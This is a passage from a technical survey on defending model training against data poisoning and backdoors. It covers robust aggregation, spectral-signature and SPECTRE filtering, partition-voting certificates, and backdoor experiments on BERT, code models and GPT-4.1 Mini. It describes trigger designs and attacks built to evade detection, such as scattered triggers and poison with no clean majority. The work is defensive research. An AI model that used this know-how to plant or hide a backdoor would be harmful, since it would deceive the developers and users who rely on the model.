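They also argue that the computational bottleneck is hard to avoid. They prove that, for certain inputs, anyone who can compute a dimension-independent robust average can also quickly find the approximate direction of largest variance. Exact methods for finding that direction take time proportional to d³. But they note that approximate methods take about n²d time, which is far less than d³ when n is 100, so blocks are avoidable when there are few vectors to compare.

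### A filter without blocks

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) presents such a filter, RandEigen. It projects the vectors down to a few thousand coordinates and uses the projections to run a randomized filter. It stops when the largest variance no longer changes or when it has removed 5ε of the vectors, so it doesn't need to know the clean variance.

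They tested it with a fifth of the workers malicious. The table shows accuracy under HiDRA, with the unattacked plain average for comparison.

| Task | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Block-wise filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of text | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

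The sentiment task used BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, fine-tuned by 20 workers. RandEigen also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack on BERT from 100% to 6.6%. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by about two points. It took around two seconds per step, compared with over 30 for the block-wise filters and at most 0.01 for a plain average.

The proof is much weaker than these results. It limits the expected error to β√‖Σ_S‖, where Σ_S is the covariance of the clean vectors in the sample and

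β = √20(2/ε + 2)

This grows as contamination falls, from about 116 at ε = 1/12, the highest level the proof covers, to about 900 at 1%. If BERT's gradients had equal variance in every direction, 1% poison of typical length could move even a plain average by only about 116 standard deviations. The bound is independent of the dimension only if ‖Σ_S‖ is, and when there are far more parameters than vectors, ‖Σ_S‖ can be enormous by chance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses a different filter that also works without knowing the clean covariance. Its error depends on the largest variance in any direction rather than the total variance, which can improve the bound by a factor of √d over standard aggregation rules.

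HiDRA is also an easy test for RandEigen, because it was designed to stay below a fixed threshold that RandEigen doesn't have. Twenty workers sending identical vectors stand out even when there are far more dimensions than workers, for the same reason that ten aligned poisoned gradients stand out in a batch.

The results closest to data poisoning come from ordinary centralized training. On handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues tested two targeted attacks that poisoned less than 5% of the data. RandEigen reduced the attacks' success rates from 87% to 4.2% and from 93% to 3.1%. The poisoned examples had unusual gradients at the first training step, which made them easy to remove. Lee and colleagues caution that other attacks might achieve their goal without shifting any single update much.

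### Language models trained by strangers

In September 2025, *Go With The Flow* described work on decentralized training of large language models with Byzantine participants as "non-existent". Large projects have since let strangers contribute computing power, but they rely mainly on protections other than robust averaging.

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join freely. A validator tests some submitted updates by measuring how much each lowers the model's loss on small batches of text. It also checks that an update helps more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which discourages copying. The system then rescales the selected updates using their median length and takes a plain average. Like clipping, rescaling prevents one participant from dominating the average with a very large update. The loss test can catch useless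 or destructive updates, but an update that plants a backdoor can also lower the loss on ordinary text.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with 330 contributed machines. To prevent malicious behaviour, a gatekeeper checks the software package of each machine that joins. For fine-tuning, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined a blockchain with financial incentives for honest work in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*. They report that attack success rates fell by 68% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

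Even a perfect defence against dishonest workers could miss poisoned data, because an honest worker that receives a poisoned document will still compute its gradient correctly. If 250 such documents were spread at random over 100 workers, about 92 workers would receive at least one during training. A worker would also average the poisoned gradient with those of its clean documents in the same step, so its update would look more normal than the poisoned gradient alone.

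## Can robust covariance estimation find poisoned examples?

Developers can also use robust statistics to find poisoned examples and delete them before a final training run. To do this, they examine the network's representations of the training examples, which have a few thousand coordinates instead of the billions in a gradient. But detecting poison is harder than estimating a mean accurately, because detection works only if the poison stands out, while an estimate can be accurate with poison still in the data.

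### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues called the trace that poisoned images leave in the covariance of a network's representations a spectral signature, and they used it in a five-step defence:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, collect the network's representations of the images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction along which these vectors vary most.
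4. Score each image by the square of its component along that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

This amounts to a single pass of a filter without a stopping rule. It removes images from every class, including those without any poison.

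The method works class by class because the poisoned images come from another class but carry the target label, so they form a small second group among the images with that label. The trigger alone predicts a poisoned image's label, so training favors a strong response to it in the network. When the method was applied to raw pixels, the images varied too much for the trigger to show up.

They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In the 16 runs they highlight, the method removed all the poison nine times and left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison. Even with 57 poisoned images left, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, so a filter can stop a backdoor without finding every poisoned example. Accuracy on clean images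 hardly changed.

Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into "pets". The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs that targeted this class. But cats and dogs are both large groups, and a small harmless group is more likely to resemble poisoned data.

### How far apart must the groups be?

Let μ_D be the mean representation of the clean images in a class and μ_W the mean of the poisoned ones. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and let ε be the poisoned share of the class. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

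‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

More precisely, a cutoff then exists along the direction of largest variance, with less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images within it.

The proof uses the variance calculation behind the filter. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² to the variance along the line that joins their means. Under the condition, this is nearly 6σ² when ε is small, while the spread within the groups adds at most σ² in any direction. The direction of largest variance must therefore be close to that line. At most a fraction ε of the clean images can be more than σ/√ε from their mean along any line, so a cutoff fits between the groups.

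The required distance is about 11σ at ε = 5% and about 1,900σ at ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, the fraction in the largest gibberish experiment.

A language model's representations may be too close together for such a gap. If the model rescales every representation to length √d, with d = 5,120 coordinates, the length is about 72 and no two means can be more than about 143 apart. A gap of 1,900σ would then require clean representations to have a standard deviation below about 0.07 in every direction, so all clean texts would have almost the same representation. If σ is 1, the condition can't hold for any ε below about 0.03%.

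The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the paper's statistics show. Adding backdoored planes to the bird class moved the mean representation by 6.2. If there were 500 planes and 5,000 birds, the two group means were about 68 apart. The largest singular value reported for the clean birds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17, so the gap was roughly 4σ, about half the 8σ that the lemma requires at this share of poison. For backdoored cars labelled as cats, the gap was about 5.6σ. The method can therefore succeed at gaps well below the proven threshold, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

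The sample was also too small for the proof, which needs about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of coordinates in each representation and ε is the poisoned fraction. With 4,096 coordinates and 5% poison, that is about 82,000 images, but the class had only 5,000.

Language models raise two further problems. First, pretraining text has no class labels. Searching within a class makes the poison easier to find, because 250 images are 5% of a CIFAR-10 class but only 0.5% of the whole dataset, so the developer would need another way to narrow the search. Second, the method requires a full training run to obtain the representations and another after the removal. Computing the final representations takes about a third as much arithmetic as a training run, so the total would be roughly 2.3 times the compute of ordinary training. A developer could reduce this by taking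 the representations from a smaller model, if the smaller model also learns the backdoor.

### Whitening the data first

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed that the spectral-signature method often fails when poisoned examples are fewer or more varied. In one test, 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger produced an attack success rate of 62.7%. After the method removed the images it flagged, the rate rose to 83.4%, because most of the removed images were clean.

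The method fails in such cases because clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the poison differs from the clean data in a direction where clean data hardly vary, it adds too little variance to make that the direction of greatest variance. The method then scores images along a direction unrelated to the poison.

SPECTRE, the defence that Hayase and colleagues propose, corrects for this by whitening the data. It does the following for the suspected class:

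1. Project the representations onto their k main directions of variation.
2. Robustly estimate the mean and covariance of the clean part, using the 2017 filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues.
3. Use these estimates to whiten all the projected vectors.
4. Give each vector an outlier score, remove the highest-scoring examples, and retrain. As before, the number to remove is 1.5 times the expected amount of poison.

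The estimate in step 2 has to be robust because poison increases the variance along its own direction. Whitening with the ordinary covariance would divide by that inflated variance and hide part of the poison again.

The score in step 4 comes from earlier work on robust means and is called the quantum entropy score. If h is a whitened vector and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, the score is

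hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

The matrix Q weights each direction according to how much its variance exceeds 1. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of h divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared component of h along the direction of largest variance. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout. With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, α = 4 left no poisoned images, while using only the top direction left 118. With 250 poisoned images and a two-pixel trigger, α = 4 left 30, compared with 69 for length alone and 97 for the top direction alone.

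SPECTRE's performance also depends on k, the number of directions kept in the projection. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison, but a large k can include directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, making the covariance estimate unreliable. For each of many values of k, SPECTRE removes the suspicious examples, whitens all the data with the covariance of what remains, and computes the average score. It then keeps the k with the highest average, since poison should score highly once the covariance comes from clean data. With k fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed as little as 4% of the poison in one test. With the automatic choice, it always removed at least 87.1%. The same search over all classes identified the attacker's target class in every test where the attack had succeeded more than a third of the time.

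The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after retraining. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains one of three pixels and each test image contains all three. This splits the poison into smaller groups with weaker signatures. The two-pattern attack does the same with faint stripes.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
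| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| One striped pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Two striped patterns | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE also removed all the poisoned images in each of nine tests where their labels looked correct to a human. The spectral-signature method removed none of them in four of those tests.

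SPECTRE, which whitens with a robust covariance estimate, removed 123 of the 125 poisoned images in the three-pixel attack. A version that used the ordinary covariance removed 37, and a version without whitening removed none. For the two-pattern attack, the corresponding numbers were 124, 0 and 0. This is good evidence that robust covariance estimation can help against backdoors, and not only against attacks on average accuracy.

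But the covariance theorem doesn't explain these results. It assumes that the clean data is Gaussian and that there are about d²/ε² examples. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is 6.7 billion examples, but the class had 5,000. Projecting to 100 dimensions reduces the requirement to 4 million, and projecting to 20 reduces it to 160,000, which is still 32 times the number in the class.

A pretraining corpus has more examples but a much smaller share of poison. The 127 million sequences in the largest gibberish experiment would be enough for the theorem to apply in 100 dimensions with an ε of about 1%. The covariance estimate could then be off by about 4%, ignoring constants. To add that much variance, 250 poisoned sequences would have to lie about 150 clean standard deviations from the mean. A trigger that clean text never contains might put them that far out, because clean data could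 have almost no variance along the trigger's direction. But 250 near-copies of an unusual web page could also lie that far out.

### A proof for Gaussian representations

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gave what they describe as the first theoretical justification for backdoor defences based on robust covariance estimation. They assume that the clean and poisoned representations with the target label follow two Gaussian distributions, and that the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. Let ξ be the largest ratio of poisoned to clean variance in any direction. They measure the gap between the groups after whitening:

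ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)(μ_p − μ_c)‖

Here μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the clean representations, and μ_p is the mean of the poisoned ones. For any whole number m, if

ρ ≥ c_m √(log(1/ε) + ξ)

and there are at least about d²/ε³ examples, SPECTRE's filter reduces the poisoned fraction from ε to at most a constant times ε^m, with probability at least 9/10. The constants depend on m, and the theorem doesn't give their values.

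This condition grows much more slowly as poison becomes scarce. Ignoring constants, √log(1/ε) is about 1.7 at 5% poison and 3.7 at ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 11 and 1,900 for the earlier lemma. A Gaussian has very few points far from its centre, so a cutoff can be much closer to it. Whitening also helps, because then only the clean variance along the poison's direction matters.

The sample requirement is the main obstacle. With 100 dimensions and ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, d²/ε³ is more than 10²¹ examples.

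Even where the theorem applies, enough poison may remain for a backdoor. With m = 3, the filter reduces poison from 1% of the dataset to about one example in a million, ignoring constants. But the theorem requires at least d²/ε³ examples, and a share ε³ of that minimum is d² examples. With 100 dimensions, 10,000 poisoned examples could therefore remain, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish attack. A larger m gives a stronger bound but may require the groups to be further apart.

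Wang and colleagues found in experiments that the effect of a little poison left after filtering can build up over many rounds of federated learning. They used SPECTRE to screen each participant's average representation for the target class. The filter missed some malicious participants, and the model gradually learned the backdoor from them. With 15% of participants malicious, the attack success rate reached 99.0% on handwritten digits and 75.8% on CIFAR-10. With seven other defences, and with a version of SPECTRE that used gradients, the rate was at least 87% on both tasks.

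To address this, they trained a second "shadow" model on the filtered data and stopped early, before it learned the backdoor. The shadow model takes over whenever the main model predicts the attacker's target class. This reduced attack success rates to 0.7% and 1.4%. They also proved that, for a simplified two-layer network, early stopping prevents the backdoor if the filter leaves little enough poison.

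Early stopping works only if the model learns the real task before the backdoor. When 3% of participants were malicious, a digit classifier reached 99% accuracy while the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time, but when 25% were malicious, the classifier learned the backdoor first. Early stopping would be hard to use in pretraining, where the model would lose much of its ability and the developer can't watch for one target class.

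### Poison that blends in

Every result so far depends on the poisoned representations being far from the clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature, which suggests that this won't always be true. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the two were separated in a wide range of published attacks on image classifiers. They then designed attacks that avoided this separation, even though the attacker controlled only a small part of the training data.

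In these attacks, some images with the trigger keep their correct labels. The network can't fit them by relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. The poisoned training images also contain weaker and more varied versions of the trigger than the test images do, which scatters their representations. Qi and colleagues report that the attacks have a high success rate, cause almost no loss of clean accuracy, and evade existing defences based on separation, among which they include SPECTRE.

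The theorems on robust estimation allow this outcome, because poison that resembles clean data hardly changes the mean or covariance. The network can still learn a backdoor from this poison, because training can pick up a pattern that neither statistic captures.

Another image attack, Marksman, lets the attacker choose a different wrong answer for each input. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, compared the spectral scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images on each of several datasets and found no clear separation. This is weaker evidence about data poisoning than Qi and colleagues' result, because the attacker also controlled the training procedure. Doan and colleagues did show that the same triggers can work through poisoned data alone, with success rates of at least 99.1% on separately trained networks. But they describe the spectral-signature method as computing its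 top direction from a small set of clean samples, whereas the original method uses the whole contaminated class. If they ran it that way, the poison couldn't have affected the direction.

### Tests on code models

Tests on code models are closer to the language model setting. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) reports that earlier work found spectral signatures detect fixed and syntactic triggers well in simple code models. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and attacks in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

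They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code and text, to summarize Python functions. The poison taught the model to give the same false summary for any function that contained a trigger. The fixed trigger was always the same, the grammatical trigger varied at random, and the adaptive trigger depended on the surrounding code. Without a defence, all three triggers worked every time, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

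For code, the usual version of the method scores examples along the top ten directions instead of one. The researchers compared it with 28 configurations that varied the number of directions, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. The table shows attack success rates after the defence.

| Trigger | Poison | Usual settings | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
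| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The method generally did worse with more poison, although more poison should add more variance and be easier to detect. A likely reason is that the 28 configurations discarded 10% or 15% of the data, which is at least ten times the amount of poison when 1% of the data is poisoned but at most 1.5 times when 10% is.

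At 1% poison, the attack success rate averaged 10.8% for configurations with at least ten directions and 97.8% for those with one to three. This agrees with Hayase and colleagues' finding that when poison is scarce, it often lies outside the directions in which the data vary most.

No configuration worked against every attack, and a developer has no obvious way to choose the best one because measuring attack success requires the trigger. Le and colleagues looked for a substitute and found that the share of clean examples in the remaining data predicted attack success fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The more common measure, the share of poison removed, had a correlation of only 0.31. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so they can help researchers but not a developer with a suspicious dataset.

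A smaller test used 1% poison on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model with 1.5 billion parameters. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 reduced the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one. The fixed trigger still succeeded every time, because the 0.08% of the remaining training data that was poisoned was enough to implant the backdoor. The success rates for the other two triggers may rest on few test examples, since the measure counts only triggered examples that the defence fails to remove.

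These experiments used the ordinary covariance, so they show the limits of spectral signatures on code without testing whether SPECTRE's robust whitening would help.

### A fine-tuning set with no clean majority

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also tested SPECTRE on data for a commercial language model. The data consisted of short answers to ordinary instructions. The answers look harmless, but a model fine-tuned on them comes to favour a particular person, country or religion. They measured this by asking the model 50 questions, such as which religion it likes best, and counting how often it named the target.

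The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini after each defence filtered the training data. As a control, the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

| Target | Random removal | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 72% | 56% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 65% | 57% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Without poison, the model named none of the four targets. SPECTRE did about as well as random removal. The largest difference, ten percentage points for Catholicism, is five of 50 answers and could easily be due to chance.

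Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so theorems that require a clean majority didn't apply. A filter removes examples that differ from the rest, and here the rest were poisoned too. The failure is therefore consistent with the theory, but the case is realistic. A developer who gets an entire fine-tuning set from one supplier has no clean majority if that supplier is malicious.

The test also departed from SPECTRE's design by taking representations from a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, rather than from the model trained on the poison. Spectral signatures are supposed to arise because training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, and a model that wasn't trained on the poison lacks that strengthened response.

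Better representations might not have helped much, because individual examples seem to contain little evidence of the attack. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled poison for these same four targets and discarded every example it flagged. The attack still succeeded 34% of the time for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the United Kingdom, though its success rate for Stalin fell to zero. A language model given an exact description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A filter that compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the dataset flagged at most 5.4%.

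The researchers also mixed poisoned and clean data, using Gemma 3, an open model from Google, with Catholicism as the target. Here the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The type of instruction also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended instructions, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for answers to moderately open-ended ones.

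The contamination fraction is a sensible measure of the threat from an attack like this, unlike with the gibberish backdoor. Adding enough trusted data can weaken the attack even if the developer never identifies a poisoned example. A mixture with 40% poison has a clean majority, but 40% is far above the roughly 3% that Sever's proof covers.

A backdoored version used 50,000 examples, half of them poisoned. After training on it, models mentioned Catholicism more often when a prompt referred to Reagan. The effect persisted after filtering by the informed language model and after another model paraphrased every answer. With half the data poisoned, there is again no clean majority, so even a perfectly implemented robust estimator would have no guarantee.

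Questioning the trained model sometimes revealed poisoning that filtering had missed. When the researchers asked models poisoned without a backdoor about their preferences, a judge model flagged something suspicious in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Questioning worked substantially less well on backdoored models because the questions usually lacked the trigger.

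## Which guarantees do cover targeted attacks and backdoors?

A robust average still combines every training example into one model, and accurate averages leave room for a wrong answer on one chosen input. Pointwise certificates come from a different design, which limits how much of the system any single example can reach. Levine and Feizi built the first such defence against attackers who may insert or delete arbitrary examples. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation, has four steps:

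1. Compute a number (a hash) from the content of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of S shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with a fixed random seed and the examples in a fixed order.
3. Run all S models on each new input.
4. Return the answer that gets the most votes.

If the winning answer leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, inserting or deleting up to k training examples cannot change the result. An example's hash depends only on that example, so each insertion or deletion changes only one shard. At worst, that shard's model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After k changes, the lead is still at least one. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different shards.

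The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the clean data. Heavy tails, duplicates and small harmless groups can make the models less accurate but can't invalidate a certificate. The developer can compute a certificate without knowing the contamination fraction, but needs to know it to judge whether k is large enough.

The certificate also applies to inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. The developer can count the votes when a query arrives, so they don't need to know the trigger in advance. If the training set contains at most k poisoned examples and the lead is at least 2k + 1, the vote would have produced the same answer without the poison. A backdoor that works in many shards would shrink the lead on triggered queries,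 and the developer could have the system decline to act whenever the lead is too small.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on small image datasets in 2020. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes for which the vote was provably correct on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
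|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

More shards allow larger certificates, since k can't exceed half the number of shards. But each model then learns from less data, so the models' predictions differ more often and the lead shrinks. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 shards made both the accuracy and the certificate worse. Nine changes is far fewer than the 125 poisoned images that planted a one-pixel backdoor in the SPECTRE experiments. The vote is also less accurate than an ordinary network, at 70% compared with over 92%.

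Results are much better when an attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified at least half of the test images against 392 wrong labels. This method doesn't carry over to pretraining on text, because an attacker who writes a page controls both the inputs and the labels.

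The basic proof pessimistically assumes that one poisoned example can control a shard's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how each shard's model would respond to wrong labels. When the individual models are robust, a few shards can give stronger guarantees than many. The calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide networks, and it covers only label flipping.

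### What covering 250 documents would cost

To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, the developer needs a lead of 501 votes, which takes at least 501 shards even if all their models agree. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens 501 ways leaves about 519 million tokens per shard. By the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 26 million parameters, whereas the whole corpus would support one with 13 billion. If the models split three to one, the lead is half the number of shards, so the developer would need 1,002 shards, with models half as large.

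Computing power isn't the main obstacle at these sizes. Each of the 501 models is about 500 times smaller than the single large model and trains on about a 500th of the data, so training all of them takes roughly a 500th of the computation. Answering a query takes about as much computation as running the large model, because all 501 models have to run and together they have about 13 billion parameters. But the answer is the majority vote of models with only 26 million parameters each. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would support 501 models with a billion parameters each, still about 500 times smaller than the single model it could otherwise support.

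The developer could instead hash each page's web domain, so that all pages from one site go to the same shard. The proof would then hold against up to 250 malicious sites, however many pages each has. This would help against someone who buys expired domains, but much less against someone who posts comments on thousands of unrelated sites.

In practice, far fewer shards might stop the attack. With ten shards, each model would train on about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and the gibberish backdoor failed when a model trained on 100. Each shard would also have enough text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But an attacker who knew about the shards could post ten times as many documents, and the certificate would cover at most four poisoned documents.

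### Certificates for generated text

A language model's output is a long sequence in which each token depends on the ones before it, so a vote among a few classes doesn't carry over directly. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) adapts the method by separating two properties. An output is stable against k changes to the training data if no k changes could alter any of its tokens. It is valid if no k changes could produce a particular harmful output. Advice on cleaning a kitchen counter can safely begin with either "You" or "To", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

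Validity is often much easier to certify than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer, with eight votes for "You", seven for "To" and five for "First". Changing a single vote could change the winner, so there is no stability certificate. But an attacker who wants the answer to begin with "Mix", which has no votes, must control at least six models. With five, "Mix" could at best tie, because at least one of the other three words would still have five or more of the remaining 15 votes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this minimum. It moves votes to the target from the leading answer until that answer ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on until the target wins.

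For longer outputs, the models vote on one token at a time, and all of them continue from the winning token. If k changes can't alter the first winning token, the second vote starts from the same text, and so on. The stability certificate for a passage is therefore the smallest among those for its tokens. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which requires less coordination, but their votes may then be split among different wordings of the same answer.

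In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and, on each shard, fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with a billion parameters. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. That is essentially the maximum for 500 shards, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the choice is correct. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning.

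All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, which helps explain how 100 examples each could be enough. This shared starting point also limits the certificate to the fine-tuning data, because a backdoor planted during pretraining could be present in every model and change all 500 votes.

Certificates for free-form text were much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on human preferences between answers, using 20 shards. The standard vote certified on average only about the first six tokens of an answer as stable with one change allowed, and less than one token with nine. A variant with a run-off between the leading candidates raised the average for one change to about eight tokens.

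Validity lasted longer. The test measured how far an attacker could push the models along known unsafe answers. On average, the attacker could not force the first 20 to 25 tokens with one change allowed, or the first eight or nine with nine changes. A collective version of the certificate kept this at 21 tokens or more even with nine changes, because it assumes that the attacker must spread the same poison over many prompts. That assumption doesn't fit an attacker who cares about only one prompt, so the lower figures apply to targeted attacks.

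They also tested a real backdoor, which made the models mention a chosen company, person or topic when a prompt ended with a certain question. The attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data. In the most vulnerable cases, the attack succeeded 40% to 48% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote of 20 models. No certificate covers this result, because the poisoned data reaches all 20 shards and the certificates allow for at most nine changes.

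Voting helped even though every shard contained 10% poison, possibly because Ghitu and Wicker gave each of the 20 models a twentieth of the single model's training steps. Each model therefore saw far fewer poisoned examples, although the share was the same. If the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor forms, as in many of the language-model experiments, splitting the data would weaken the backdoor in each model even before the vote. A comparison with a single model trained for equally few steps would show how much the voting itself contributed.

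The amount of computation needed at the time of use remains an unsolved problem. One tool call took 0.3 seconds with a single model and 150 seconds with 500 models run in turn on one graphics processor. Running them in parallel would restore the original speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers lets the models share most of their computation, which made the vote up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

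Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors among the open problems. Their reported certificates are for ordinary test prompts, and a prompt with a trigger needs its own vote count. A developer can compute that count when the prompt arrives but can't know it in advance.

### How much poison could any defence tolerate?

Better algorithms might reduce these drawbacks, but there may be a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the most likely label of an input x with reasonable confidence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the training set has N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones and still predict that label correctly.

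Part of the reasoning is a theorem about telling two distributions apart. Suppose the correct answer for x depends on whether the clean data come from distribution U or distribution V. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell whether the data come from U or V. An attacker can make a sample of N examples from U look exactly like a sample from V by changing δN of them on average. If about 1/δ clean examples are also enough for the learner, then n is about 1/δ, and this attack changes about N/n examples.

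Wang and colleagues verified the relationship for three kinds of classification problem, including one in which each class is a Gaussian cluster. If it holds in general, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The developer can split the N training examples into N/n shards of n each, and if the correct answer wins by a fixed share of the votes, the certificate is a fixed fraction of N/n.

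A better defence would then need models that can learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the shard models on automatically altered copies of their images, a standard way to make better use of a small dataset. This roughly doubled the number of changes they could certify on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, with about the same accuracy.

The conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it can therefore overestimate the power of indiscriminate attacks, because poisoned data that causes an error on one input may not cause errors on others.

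The conjecture is consistent with the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the corpus, even though N/n grows with N. The conjecture limits what the best defence could tolerate, and ordinary training is not a defence. The value of n also depends on the input. Clean data contain no examples with the attacker's trigger, so n for a triggered prompt depends on whether a model can learn the right response from text without the trigger.

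Wang and colleagues solved a case with m equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated, so a learner can only memorize each one. The learner needs about m examples to learn the label of a given input, and it can tolerate about N/m poisoned examples, the number of times that input appears in the clean data. For an input that never appears there, this number is zero at any corpus size. The attacker then has no clean evidence to outweigh and needs only enough examples to teach the behaviour, so one would expect the number needed to stay nearly constant as the corpus grows.

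But a clean model can usually handle a prompt containing an unfamiliar string by ignoring the string. It learned to do so from ordinary text, so n is no larger than for many other prompts, and a suitable defence could tolerate more poison as the corpus grows. Splitting a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens into shards of 519 million would give 5,010 shards and allow certificates of up to 2,504 documents. The near-constant count may therefore be a property of ordinary training that a developer could avoid.

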